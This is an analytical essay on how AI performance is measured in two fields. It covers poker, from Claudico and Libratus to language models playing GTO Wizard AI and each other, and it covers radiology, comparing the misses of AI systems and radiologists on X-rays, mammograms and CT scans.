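In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four of the world's best players. Crowe (2015) reports in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* that the professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Bjorn Li won 529,033 chips, Doug Polk 213,671 and Dong Kim 70,491, while Jason Les lost 80,482.

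Tuomas Sandholm, who directed Claudico's development, called this a statistical tie because the professionals' lead was less than half of 1% of the 170 million chips bet. Polk disagreed and said the humans had the edge.

The share of chips bet is a poor test of whether a match was a tie, because nearly every good result in poker would count as one. A professional who won at a healthy rate of 5 bb/100 over the same 80,000 hands would finish 400,000 chips ahead, or 0.24% of the chips bet.

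A better argument for Sandholm's view is that the humans may have won by luck. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the result as inconclusive, though "on the very edge of the statistical test". That would put the humans' true advantage between about zero and 18 bb/100. The match didn't quite prove that the humans were better, but it gave no reason to think the two sides were equal. The best estimate was a human lead of 9 bb/100, and Moravčík and colleagues note that professionals consider 5 a sizable margin.

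### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

Less than two years later, DeepStack and Libratus both beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus beat them at the six-player game in 2019. Results are from the program's perspective, with 95% margins of error.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Prize money | Result (bb/100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 top professionals | 80,000 | $100,000 | −9 ± 9 |
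| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | C$8,750 | +48.6 ± 4.0 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | $200,000 | +14.7 ± 8 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 top professionals at a time | 10,000 | $50,000 | +5 ± 5 |

Moravčík and colleagues published DeepStack's margin of error. The other three are rough estimates based on the reported significance tests and standard errors.

DeepStack had the biggest win, but its opponents were probably the weakest and had the least incentive to play well. They described themselves as professionals when they registered. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that these players weren't specialists in the two-player game, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls them "non-elite". Moravčík and colleagues asked each of them to play 3,000 hands, but only 11 did, and only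 the top three won prizes.

The 11 who finished lost an average of 39 bb/100. The results for individual players imply that the 22 who stopped early lost about 74, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every hand. The six best finishers lost only about 15, although picking them for their results makes them look slightly stronger than they were.

Normally, 3,000 hands would reveal little about one player. Moravčík and colleagues used AIVAT, a method that estimates how much each deal of the cards and each of DeepStack's own random choices changed the expected winnings, then subtracts those changes. The adjustment averages zero, so it doesn't favour either side. It cut the margin of error for the whole match from 22 bb/100 to 4. The most successful finisher, Martin Sturc, won 51.5 bb/100 in actual chips, but AIVAT estimates that his play would lose 7 bb/100 on average, with a margin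 of error of 12.

Libratus provides the strongest evidence that a program can beat top professionals. Its four opponents specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em, and two of them, Kim and Les, had also played Claudico. Each received at least $20,000, and they divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of them. Libratus beat all four. If the hands were independent, the chance of such a result by luck was about 1 in 5,000.

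Libratus changed its play each night of the match by finding common opening bet sizes that its strategy handled only approximately and calculating better replies to some of them. These replies would help against anyone. It did not try to profit from its opponents' mistakes, because that could have made it exploitable itself.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. After an AIVAT adjustment, it won about 5 bb/100 against five professionals at a time. Facebook AI calls this a very strong victory. But luck could explain it almost as easily as it could explain Claudico's loss, so if that loss counts as a tie, it is hard to see why Pluribus's win is decisive.

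However, a second experiment supports the claim. Three professionals each played 5,000 hands at a table with five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 2.3 bb/100, slightly more than twice the standard error. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this game, lost 0.5 with a standard error of 1.0, which is too small a loss to show that Pluribus is better than he is.

### Winning money at an ordinary table

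Brown and Sandholm like the two-player format partly because it prevents "kingmaker scenarios", in which a bad player makes a mediocre one look good. At an ordinary table, though, much of a professional's income comes from bad players. A match between a program and one specialist does not test the skill of winning as much as possible from bad players.

None of these matches included amateurs, and none compared a program's winnings with a professional's against the same opponents. The nearest thing to direct evidence is Facebook AI's remark that Pluribus's win rate of 5 bb/100 is higher than professionals typically expect at tables with both professionals and amateurs. If Pluribus wins at least as much at a mixed table as it did against professionals, it would earn more there than a typical professional.

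That seems likely, but the true figure could be 1 or 2 rather than 5. The comparison is also with a typical professional, and the best ones may earn considerably more from amateurs, partly because they can adapt to each opponent, which Pluribus doesn't do.

DeepStack's results show that a program can win a lot from weak players without adapting. It won about 7 bb/100 from the best finisher and about 101 from each of the two worst. But no one knows how much a top professional would have won from those two players. Researchers could find out by having a program and a professional take turns at a table of amateurs, using the same cards.

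### Losing actions and wrong proportions

One way to compare language models at poker is to have each play the same program, as in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). The opponent is GTO Wizard AI, which plays an approximate equilibrium strategy. It belongs to GTO Wizard, a company that sells tools for studying equilibrium play, which poker players call "game theory optimal" (GTO).

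Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An *expected-value mistake* is an action that is never part of an equilibrium strategy and loses money against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is an action that is part of an equilibrium strategy but that the player takes too often or too rarely.

Suppose all the shared cards are out, the pot holds 100 chips, and a player can either bet 100 or check, which ends the hand. The player is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. At equilibrium, the player bets every winning hand and bluffs with half the losing ones, and the opponent calls half the bets.

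Against that opponent, a bluff wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 half the time. It averages zero, the same as checking a losing hand, so how often the player bluffs doesn't affect their average winnings. An opponent who knows the player's habits can do better by folding to someone who never bluffs and calling someone who always does. The table shows the player's average winnings in chips per hand.

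| How often the player bluffs with a losing hand | Against the fixed equilibrium opponent | Against an opponent who knows this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Never | 75 | 50 |
| Always | 75 | 50 |

Checking a winning hand, by contrast, is an expected-value mistake. The player wins 100 chips when a bet would have won 150 on average, and so gives up 50 even against the fixed opponent.

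GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark, as Provost and colleagues acknowledge, "only evaluates EV mistakes". Yet they suspect that the models also make many frequency mistakes. GPT-5.3, for example, almost never re-raised before the shared cards came out unless it had one of the very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold most hands when it did. The models also seem to choose the best action for the hand they hold without considering how they would play other hands they might have held, which makes them predictable.

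### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands without tools such as odds calculators. The table shows some of the AIVAT-adjusted results. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 used their "extra high" reasoning setting.

| Player | Result (bb/100) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
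| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always folding | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Always going all-in | −380.6 | 2.2 |

A player who always folds loses less here than the usual 75 bb/100, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first. The top three models are too close to rank, but models have improved greatly since GPT-4, which did much worse than always folding.

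The models make some mistakes that a professional rarely would. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 misread its own cards, mostly by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that it held a king and a queen and had nothing, when it had three fours.

Provost and colleagues mention that strong professionals win about 5 bb/100. The 21 bb/100 difference between this figure and GPT-5.3's −16 doesn't measure how much worse the model is than a professional, because the professionals' figure comes from games against people and the model's comes from games against a program that might beat those professionals too. It would be equally wrong to conclude that the specialists who lost 14.7 bb/100 to Libratus were about 20 bb/100 worse than a professional.

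GPT-5.3's score of −16 does not show that it is about as good as those specialists, because they played Libratus and it played GTO Wizard AI. Even players with equal scores against the same program could make very different frequency mistakes. A professional playing against GPT-5.3 could learn to exploit its predictable re-raises, which did not lower its score against GTO Wizard AI. A fair comparison would require professionals to play GTO Wizard AI as well, or the model to play people.

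The company's description of its own program also deserves some caution. Provost and colleagues call GTO Wizard AI superhuman and say its exploitability is close to zero, but their evidence is a win over Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100. Slumbot won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, although Lisý and Bowling had found an earlier version easy to exploit. Beating Slumbot shows that GTO Wizard AI is strong, but not how it would do against people or an opponent trained to beat it.

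Li and colleagues tested newer models on the same benchmark in May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 with the default instructions, which is too close to GPT-5.3's result to show an improvement. The researchers then added a program that identifies the type of situation, gives the model relevant advice written by expert players, and limits it to reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 bb/100. Claude Opus 4.6's losses fell from 20.4 to 8.0, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.0 to 8.7.

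The smaller losses show how well the models play with a good deal of help from human expertise. Li and colleagues call this expert-level poker, but no human experts played in the test. They note that, with help, all three models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. That doesn't mean the models would beat Slumbot, since margins in poker aren't additive.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight older models against several programs in Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em. All eight lost to the equilibrium program in both games, but some of them beat weaker programs that had learned by trial and error. In Leduc, for example, GPT-4.1-mini lost 24 chips to the equilibrium program and won 60.5 from a weaker program.

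Each pairing lasted only 100 hands, so many of the results could be luck. In limit hold'em, o4-mini won 111 chips from one of the weaker programs and lost 105 to another. But the language models lost all sixteen of their pairings against equilibrium play. That is a clear pattern, even though the researchers reused the same sets of cards, which makes the results less independent.

### Game Arena and the choice of opponents

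In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play each other at two-player no-limit hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair and 900,000 in total. They dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping the players' seats and cards the second time, so that neither side benefited much from better cards.

| Model | Result (bb/100) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 |
| o3 | +29.7 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 |
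| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 |

GPT-5.2's first place is secure because it beat all nine opponents. Grok 4's third place depends much more on which opponents it faced. It had a winning record against only three of the nine, but it won a lot of money from those three, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

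Removing GPT-5 mini could change the order of the ranking, as removing Ballarat did in 2008. If GPT-5 mini at least broke even against the two Gemini models, the other seven models won an average of about 120 bb/100 from it. One such opponent among nine adds more than 13 bb/100 to a model's overall result, about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's entire score.

Yet GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it could open the betting. The two Gemini models folded to opening raises more often than any other model, 44% and 34% of the time, so they probably let GPT-5 mini take many small pots uncontested.

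There is probably also a cycle in which GPT-5 mini beats Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash beats a third model, and that model beats GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Flash made money overall, which would have been difficult without beating at least one of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini. However, GPT-5 mini's 55% win rate against Gemini 3 Flash could be luck, because each pair played at most 200 matches.

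Comparing Game Arena with the GTO Wizard Benchmark gives clearer evidence that the opponents matter. Three models took part in both.

| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) | In Game Arena (bb/100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |

Grok 4 lost twice as much to GTO Wizard AI as Gemini 3 Pro did, but it finished 42 bb/100 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in Game Arena. Both gaps are too large to be explained by luck. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time when an opponent opened with a raise, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents. Re-raising that often may lose chips against an opponent that defends correctly.

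Differences in test conditions could partly explain the reversal. Players in Game Arena started each hand with 100 big blinds, half as many as in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, and they received different instructions and could look back at earlier hands. Either way, whether Grok 4 is better at poker than Gemini 3 Pro depends on which test is used.

### Whether the models adapt

Google DeepMind, which runs Game Arena with the data-science platform Kaggle, also wants the poker test to measure adaptation. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says models must adapt to their opponents' playing styles. Each model can therefore see the full history of its current 100-hand episode, including the opponent's private cards from every finished hand, even if the opponent folded. Human players almost never get this much information. The instructions tell the models to play an equilibrium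 strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report only overall results, which don't show whether the models used this information. Grok 4 could have won its money by playing the same aggressive style against everyone. Comparing early and late hands wouldn't fully answer the question either, because both players can adapt, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A better test would give the history to only one of the two players and see whether that player wins more, much as Murgoci and colleagues did when they removed AlphaExploitem's memory.

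Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, ran a small experiment of this kind. Seven models played at one table, each starting with 1,000 chips and able to keep notes. In some sessions, a model started with its notes from an earlier session. With those notes, GPT-5.4's winnings were 115 chips a session higher, while Kimi K2's were 109 lower and Claude Opus 4.6's were 43 lower. With only ten pairs of sessions per model, all three differences could be luck.

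The models knew each other only by aliases, which stayed the same within a session. If the aliases changed between sessions, old notes might do harm. For example, a model could have used a note about one player's excessive bluffing against the wrong opponent.

Claude Opus 4.6 won the main Poker Arena tournament, gaining 15,730 chips over 1,000 hands. Grok 4 came second, gaining 3,705. Singla and colleagues also graded the models on nine skills, such as bluffing, choosing bet sizes and reading opponents. Grok 4 had the highest average grade, 0.61 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4.6 came fifth with 0.58.

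Singla and colleagues conclude that a single score misranks the models. Their evidence is weak, because the first and fifth grades are so close and the average weights all nine skills equally, regardless of how much each one matters for winning chips. The grades may be a worse measure of poker skill than chips won.

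## Radiologists and image-reading AI miss different things

A radiologist and an AI system may be equally accurate on one group of patients but differ widely in accuracy on another.

Researchers usually describe a reader of medical images with two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases the reader leaves unflagged. An AI system typically gives each image a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold its users choose. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Researchers can therefore set an AI system to match a radiologist's sensitivity, then compare which diseased cases each one misses.

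### Ten early cancers and ten advanced ones

Suppose two readers check scans of 1,000 people, of whom 50 have early cancer and 50 have advanced cancer. Reader A misses ten early cancers, and reader B misses ten advanced ones. Each also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy people. Both have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

The radiologist and the AI each miss a fifth of a different kind of cancer. Even if those rates stay the same, their scores will change if the patients have a different mix of cancers.

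| Cancers in the group | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 early, 50 advanced | 90% | 90% |
| 90 early, 10 advanced | 82% | 98% |
| 20 early, 80 advanced | 96% | 84% |

The harm can differ even in the first group. Suppose a missed advanced cancer lowers the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, while a missed early one lowers it by only 2, because most early cancers are still curable when the next scan finds them. A's ten misses then lead to an average of 0.2 additional deaths, and B's lead to 2.

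Missing an early cancer can also do more harm than missing an advanced one. If the early cancers grow fast and are curable only now, missing one might lower the patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, while a delay might lower it by only 5 for an advanced patient with a poor outlook. A's misses would then lead to 3 expected deaths and B's to 0.5. The harm depends on how much the delay changes the patient's outcome, which isn't the same as how ill the patient is. Measuring that change directly would take years of follow-up, so most studies ask a radiologist to grade each error instead.

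### Equal numbers of misses on chest X-rays

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly this comparison with real patients. The study used chest X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who didn't see the AI's output, judged 1,231 of the images abnormal. The hospitals' original radiology reports had missed 158 of these, for a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers then set a commercial AI tool's threshold so that it also missed 158.

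One chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or a report. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) defines the grades in its press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). A critical finding would make the radiologist call the referring doctor at once, check that someone had acted on it, or ask for follow-up imaging. A significant finding should lead to some action, and an insignificant one to none.

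| Grade of miss | AI | Radiology reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Significant | 51 | 44 |
| Insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The AI had almost twice as many critical misses, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.01). The differences in the other two rows could be due to chance. The AI does worse under any weighting that counts more serious misses more heavily, because it had more critical misses and more misses that were at least significant (78 against 58). With weights of 10, 3 and 0, for example, its misses add up to 423 and the reports' to 272.

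Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's situation, which the AI doesn't know. The study's method may also have contributed. A radiologist who notices a trivial change may leave it out of the report, and the study would count that as a miss. Because the researchers matched the total number of misses, every such omission allowed the AI one more miss, possibly a serious one.

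Lowering the threshold solves much of the problem. Once the AI's sensitivity reached 95.4%, it made no more critical misses than the reports did. At 98%, it still correctly cleared 53% of the normal X-rays. This tool needed a much higher sensitivity than the radiologists to be as safe as they were on critical findings.

### Breast cancers that only one of them missed

In mammograms (breast X-rays), the cancers AI misses seem less serious than those radiologists miss. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, studied cancers on which a commercial AI system and radiologists had disagreed. They started with 1,829 examinations from six European centres, which 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies.

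A cancer counted as AI-missed if the system gave it a suspicion score below 10% and at least one radiologist had flagged it. It counted as human-missed if the score was 10% or higher and at least one radiologist had not flagged it. After exclusions, 15 AI-missed and 11 human-missed cancers remained. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26 without knowing which group each belonged to.

The percentages below are shares of these descriptions, not of cancers. Fourteen radiologists produced 210 descriptions for the set of 15 cancers and 154 for the set of 11. Calcifications are tiny calcium deposits, and some patterns of them suggest cancer. The paper's text once reports suspicious calcifications in 44 of 172 descriptions of human-missed cancers, but the 28.6% beside it matches the 44 of 154 in the paper's table.

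| Radiologists' description | AI-missed (210 readings) | Human-missed (154 readings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious calcifications | 13.8% | 28.6% |
| Dense breast tissue (top two of four categories) | 41.9% | 72.1% |
| Lesion very visible | 17.1% | 26.0% |
| No visible lesion | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| Very likely malignant | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| Main finding is a mass | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Harmless-looking calcifications | 44.8% | 46.8% |
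| Unsure whether malignant | 41.4% | 40.3% |

The cancers that humans missed were also larger, with a median size of 21 mm against 9 mm for those the AI missed. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people more often overlooked a lesion entirely, while the AI more often scored it slightly too low. Both groups of cancers were hard to judge, and the 14 radiologists often disagreed about them (last three rows).

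The difference in size is the most convincing result. The difference in suspicious calcifications was not statistically significant, and with only 11 human-missed cancers, each one accounts for 9% of the group. Ten of the 11 came from one centre, in Padua, so the difference in breast density may partly reflect that centre's patients. The paper also may not fully describe how cancers were classed as "human-missed". If one radiologist's miss were enough, far more than 11 of the 421 cancers should have qualified.

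In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) set an AI system's threshold to match the average sensitivity of five radiologists. The cancers the AI missed were again smaller. Its eight misses averaged 10 mm, while the 15 cancers that at least one radiologist missed averaged 16 mm. Seven of the AI's eight misses were masses, compared with seven of the radiologists' 15. These counts need some caution, because missing eight of 95 cancers would mean a sensitivity of 92%, but the paper reports 84%.

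Missing a smaller tumour may do as much harm as missing a larger one, since screening is meant to find cancer early. But some evidence suggests that the tumours the AI misses are also less aggressive. Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* (2025) describes a study in which the cancers an AI missed had lower grades and had spread to the lymph nodes less often than those it detected. The study compared the AI's missed cancers only with those it detected, so it can't show whether the cancers radiologists miss are any different.

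### An overall score for 16 findings

A single score can also combine tasks that differ in importance. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI service with four radiologists on 229 CT scans of the chest and abdomen, which combine X-rays from many angles into cross-sections of the body. Each reader checked each scan for 16 findings.

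The researchers scored readers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. Overall, the AI scored 0.88 and the radiologists scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The scores for individual findings varied much more.

| Finding | Four radiologists | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low bone density in the spine | 0.50–0.51 | 0.90 |
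| Widened pulmonary artery | 0.52–0.57 | 0.96 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes in the chest | 0.89–0.96 | 0.85 |
| Liver masses | 0.85–0.97 | 0.79 |
| Kidney masses | 0.95–0.97 | 0.78 |
| Urinary stones | 0.77–0.82 | 0.52 |

Of the 15 findings with separate results, the AI beat all four radiologists on eight and lost to all four on six. Much of its lead came from findings that depend on measurement. The radiologists scored near 0.5 on bone density, probably because they almost never reported it, not because they tried and failed. The radiologists could have come first if the list had included more masses and fewer measurements.

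Nechaev and colleagues also graded errors by their consequences. A minor error would not change the patient's care, an intermediate one would lead to more tests or follow-up, and a major one would probably change the treatment or the main diagnosis. Of the AI's 423 errors, 63% were minor, 32% intermediate and 5% major. The minor errors included 70 missed cysts under 5 mm. Eight of the 20 major misses were liver lesions, some of which could have been metastases. A missed cyst and a missed metastasis in the same organ count equally in the AUC.

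The AI also raised false alarms more often than it missed things, while the radiologists did the opposite. The AI made 262 false alarms and 161 misses, and each radiologist made at most 27 false alarms and at least 470 misses. Both rarely made major errors. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the service, and the experts who graded the errors had seen the AI's output.

### What a second reader adds

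The value of a second reader depends on how many misses the two readers share and on how the hospital combines their answers. If the hospital flags a case whenever either reader does, the pair misses only the cases both miss, but it makes every false alarm that either makes. If both must agree, the pair makes only the false alarms they share, but it misses every case that either misses.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova et al., 2025) provides data for both rules. It covers 3,409 brain CT scans from 67 hospitals in Moscow, and 1,101 of the scans showed bleeding inside the skull. Three commercial AI services each analysed part of the sample, and the hospitals' radiologists could look at the AI's results. The AI services had a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 87.4%, while the radiologists had a sensitivity of 98.9% and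 a specificity of 99.8%. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Reader or rule | Haemorrhages missed (of 1,101) | False alarms (of 2,308) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI services | 45 | 293 |
| Radiologists who could see the AI's results | 12 | 4 |
| Flag if either does | 0 | 297 |
| Flag only if both do | 57 | 0 |

The AI and the radiologists never missed the same haemorrhage, so the "either" rule would have caught all 1,101. But someone would have had to check 305 scans that only the AI flagged to find the 12 haemorrhages that the radiologists missed. That is about 25 checks for each extra haemorrhage, which may be worthwhile in an emergency.

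Khoruzhaya and colleagues conclude that the AI and the radiologists fail for different reasons, but the lack of overlap between their misses is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the misses were unrelated, about 0.5 would be shared on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The AI and the radiologists also both had trouble with small haemorrhages and thin layers of blood on the brain's surface.

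The study could also have undercounted haemorrhages that both the radiologists and the AI missed. The experts who decided which scans showed bleeding could see the radiologists' reports and the AI's results, so they may have been less likely to notice a haemorrhage that neither mentioned. The radiologists also had access to the AI's results, so their 99.8% specificity doesn't show how well they would do alone. In all 12 of their misses, the radiologists had overlooked or rejected a correct AI result.

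In other settings, the misses overlap heavily. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers that appeared in the second breast of women who had already had cancer in the first. Radiologists detected 243 of these cancers on the mammograms, and the AI detected 271. Both found 205, the AI alone found another 66, the radiologists alone found another 38, and both missed 145.

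Together they found 309, or 68%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 81%. Error consistency, which measures shared failures beyond chance, is 0.54 for these cancers and about zero for the haemorrhages. Some of the 145 cancers that both missed may not have been visible on a mammogram, since finding them took other methods such as ultrasound or MRI, and a second reader can't help with those.

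Radiologists can also have to check many disagreements to find a few misses. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used AI to compare 25,104 chest X-rays with their finished reports and found 5,289 possible discrepancies. After two rounds of review, radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, one for every 151 discrepancies. The first reviewer spent about three seconds per case and finished in under five hours, but may have rejected some real findings at that speed.

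### A fracture tool on unfamiliar bones

An AI tool that is less accurate than radiologists can still improve their accuracy. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a commercial AI tool on 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle-bone disease. Seven radiologists read 107 X-ray examinations, then read them again eight weeks later with the AI's markings. Their average accuracy rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, although the AI's accuracy on its own was 74.8%.

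At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and this majority was right in 76 of them. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and raised a false alarm in 24. In the ten instances where the AI was right, the radiologists had usually seen a fracture that wasn't there. This comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because taking the majority view of seven readers corrects individual mistakes, while the AI's single reading had no such correction.

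Pauling and colleagues think the AI helped mainly by making the radiologists more cautious about reporting fractures. With it, the average radiologist's false alarms fell from 9.9 examinations to 4.7, and missed examinations fell from 7.9 to 5.3. But the number of individual fractures missed rose from 41 to 47 out of 206. An examination counts as correct if the radiologist finds any of its fractures, so that score can improve even when radiologists miss more individual fractures. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

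The AI's developers had not trained it specifically on children with brittle bones, which can look unusual after repeated fractures and healing. Its sensitivity was 86.2% and its specificity 57.1% in this study, compared with 93.6% and 84.6% in an earlier study of 478 children. The radiologists specialised in children's imaging, so a general doctor might not have outperformed the AI or known when to overrule it.

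### Radiologists with AI in the Swedish trial

The best evidence on pairing radiologists with AI comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

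The trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. Using the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
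| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Same, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed mainly to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

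The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The reported percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, so the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

Since the groups were randomly assigned and nearly equal in size, they should have had similar numbers of cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference in cancers found. The rest are probably cancers that would have gone unnoticed for at least two more years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better guide to harm avoided, and the trial's results on them are encouraging but inconclusive. The AI group had fewer large interval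 cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive only.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. One radiologist and AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many as the two radiologists, or about 245. The radiologist paired with AI therefore found about 16 cancers that the AI missed. The margins of error are wide enough that AI alone could have been slightly better or worse than two radiologists.

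### When the second reader follows the first

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Pairing a radiologist with AI can lose its advantage if one influences the other. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment by Adnan Taib and colleagues in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with or without AI. When the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists reading without it found the cancer 71% of the time, compared with 39% for those using it. Eye tracking suggested that radiologists using the AI searched less thoroughly when it had marked nothing.

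The AI's false alarms had no such effect. Radiologists correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged when they used the AI, and 21% when they didn't. Even without AI, the radiologists usually flagged these women too, so both seem to have found the same healthy breasts suspicious. The test contained only 14 AI misses and 14 AI false alarms, though these made up a far larger share of cases than they would in ordinary practice.

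Radiologists can also trust the AI too little. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, a radiologist made the final decision after seeing the markings of a first reader, either the AI or another radiologist. The AI and the human first readers had similar sensitivities on their own, 83.6% and 84.3%. But the final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Second readers dismissed 13 correct AI markings.

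When matched with the radiologists on sensitivity, the AI had a specificity of only 71.5% as a first reader, against their 84.5%, so the second readers saw many false markings. They were about twice as likely to correct the AI's errors as another radiologist's, but the AI made so many more errors that pairing them with it still gave worse results than pairing them with another radiologist.

### Who decides what was missed

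To count misses, researchers need a *reference standard*, an independent judgement of which patients have the disease. In the chest X-ray, CT and fracture studies, that judgement came from other radiologists. If they overlook something that the AI sees, the AI's correct answer counts as a false alarm. Giving them more information, such as earlier scans or the patient's history, reduces the problem, but they may still miss the same things as the radiologists being tested.

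Cancer studies can use biopsy results, but radiologists still influence who gets a biopsy. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that, in Norway's screening programme, the 10% of examinations the AI scored as most suspicious included 93% of the cancers found at screening and 38% of the interval cancers. By definition, the programme's radiologists had found all of the cancers in the screening group and none of the interval cancers. A study that counts only cancers found at screening therefore can't show that AI finds more than the radiologists did, and a study that counts only interval cancers can't show that it finds fewer.

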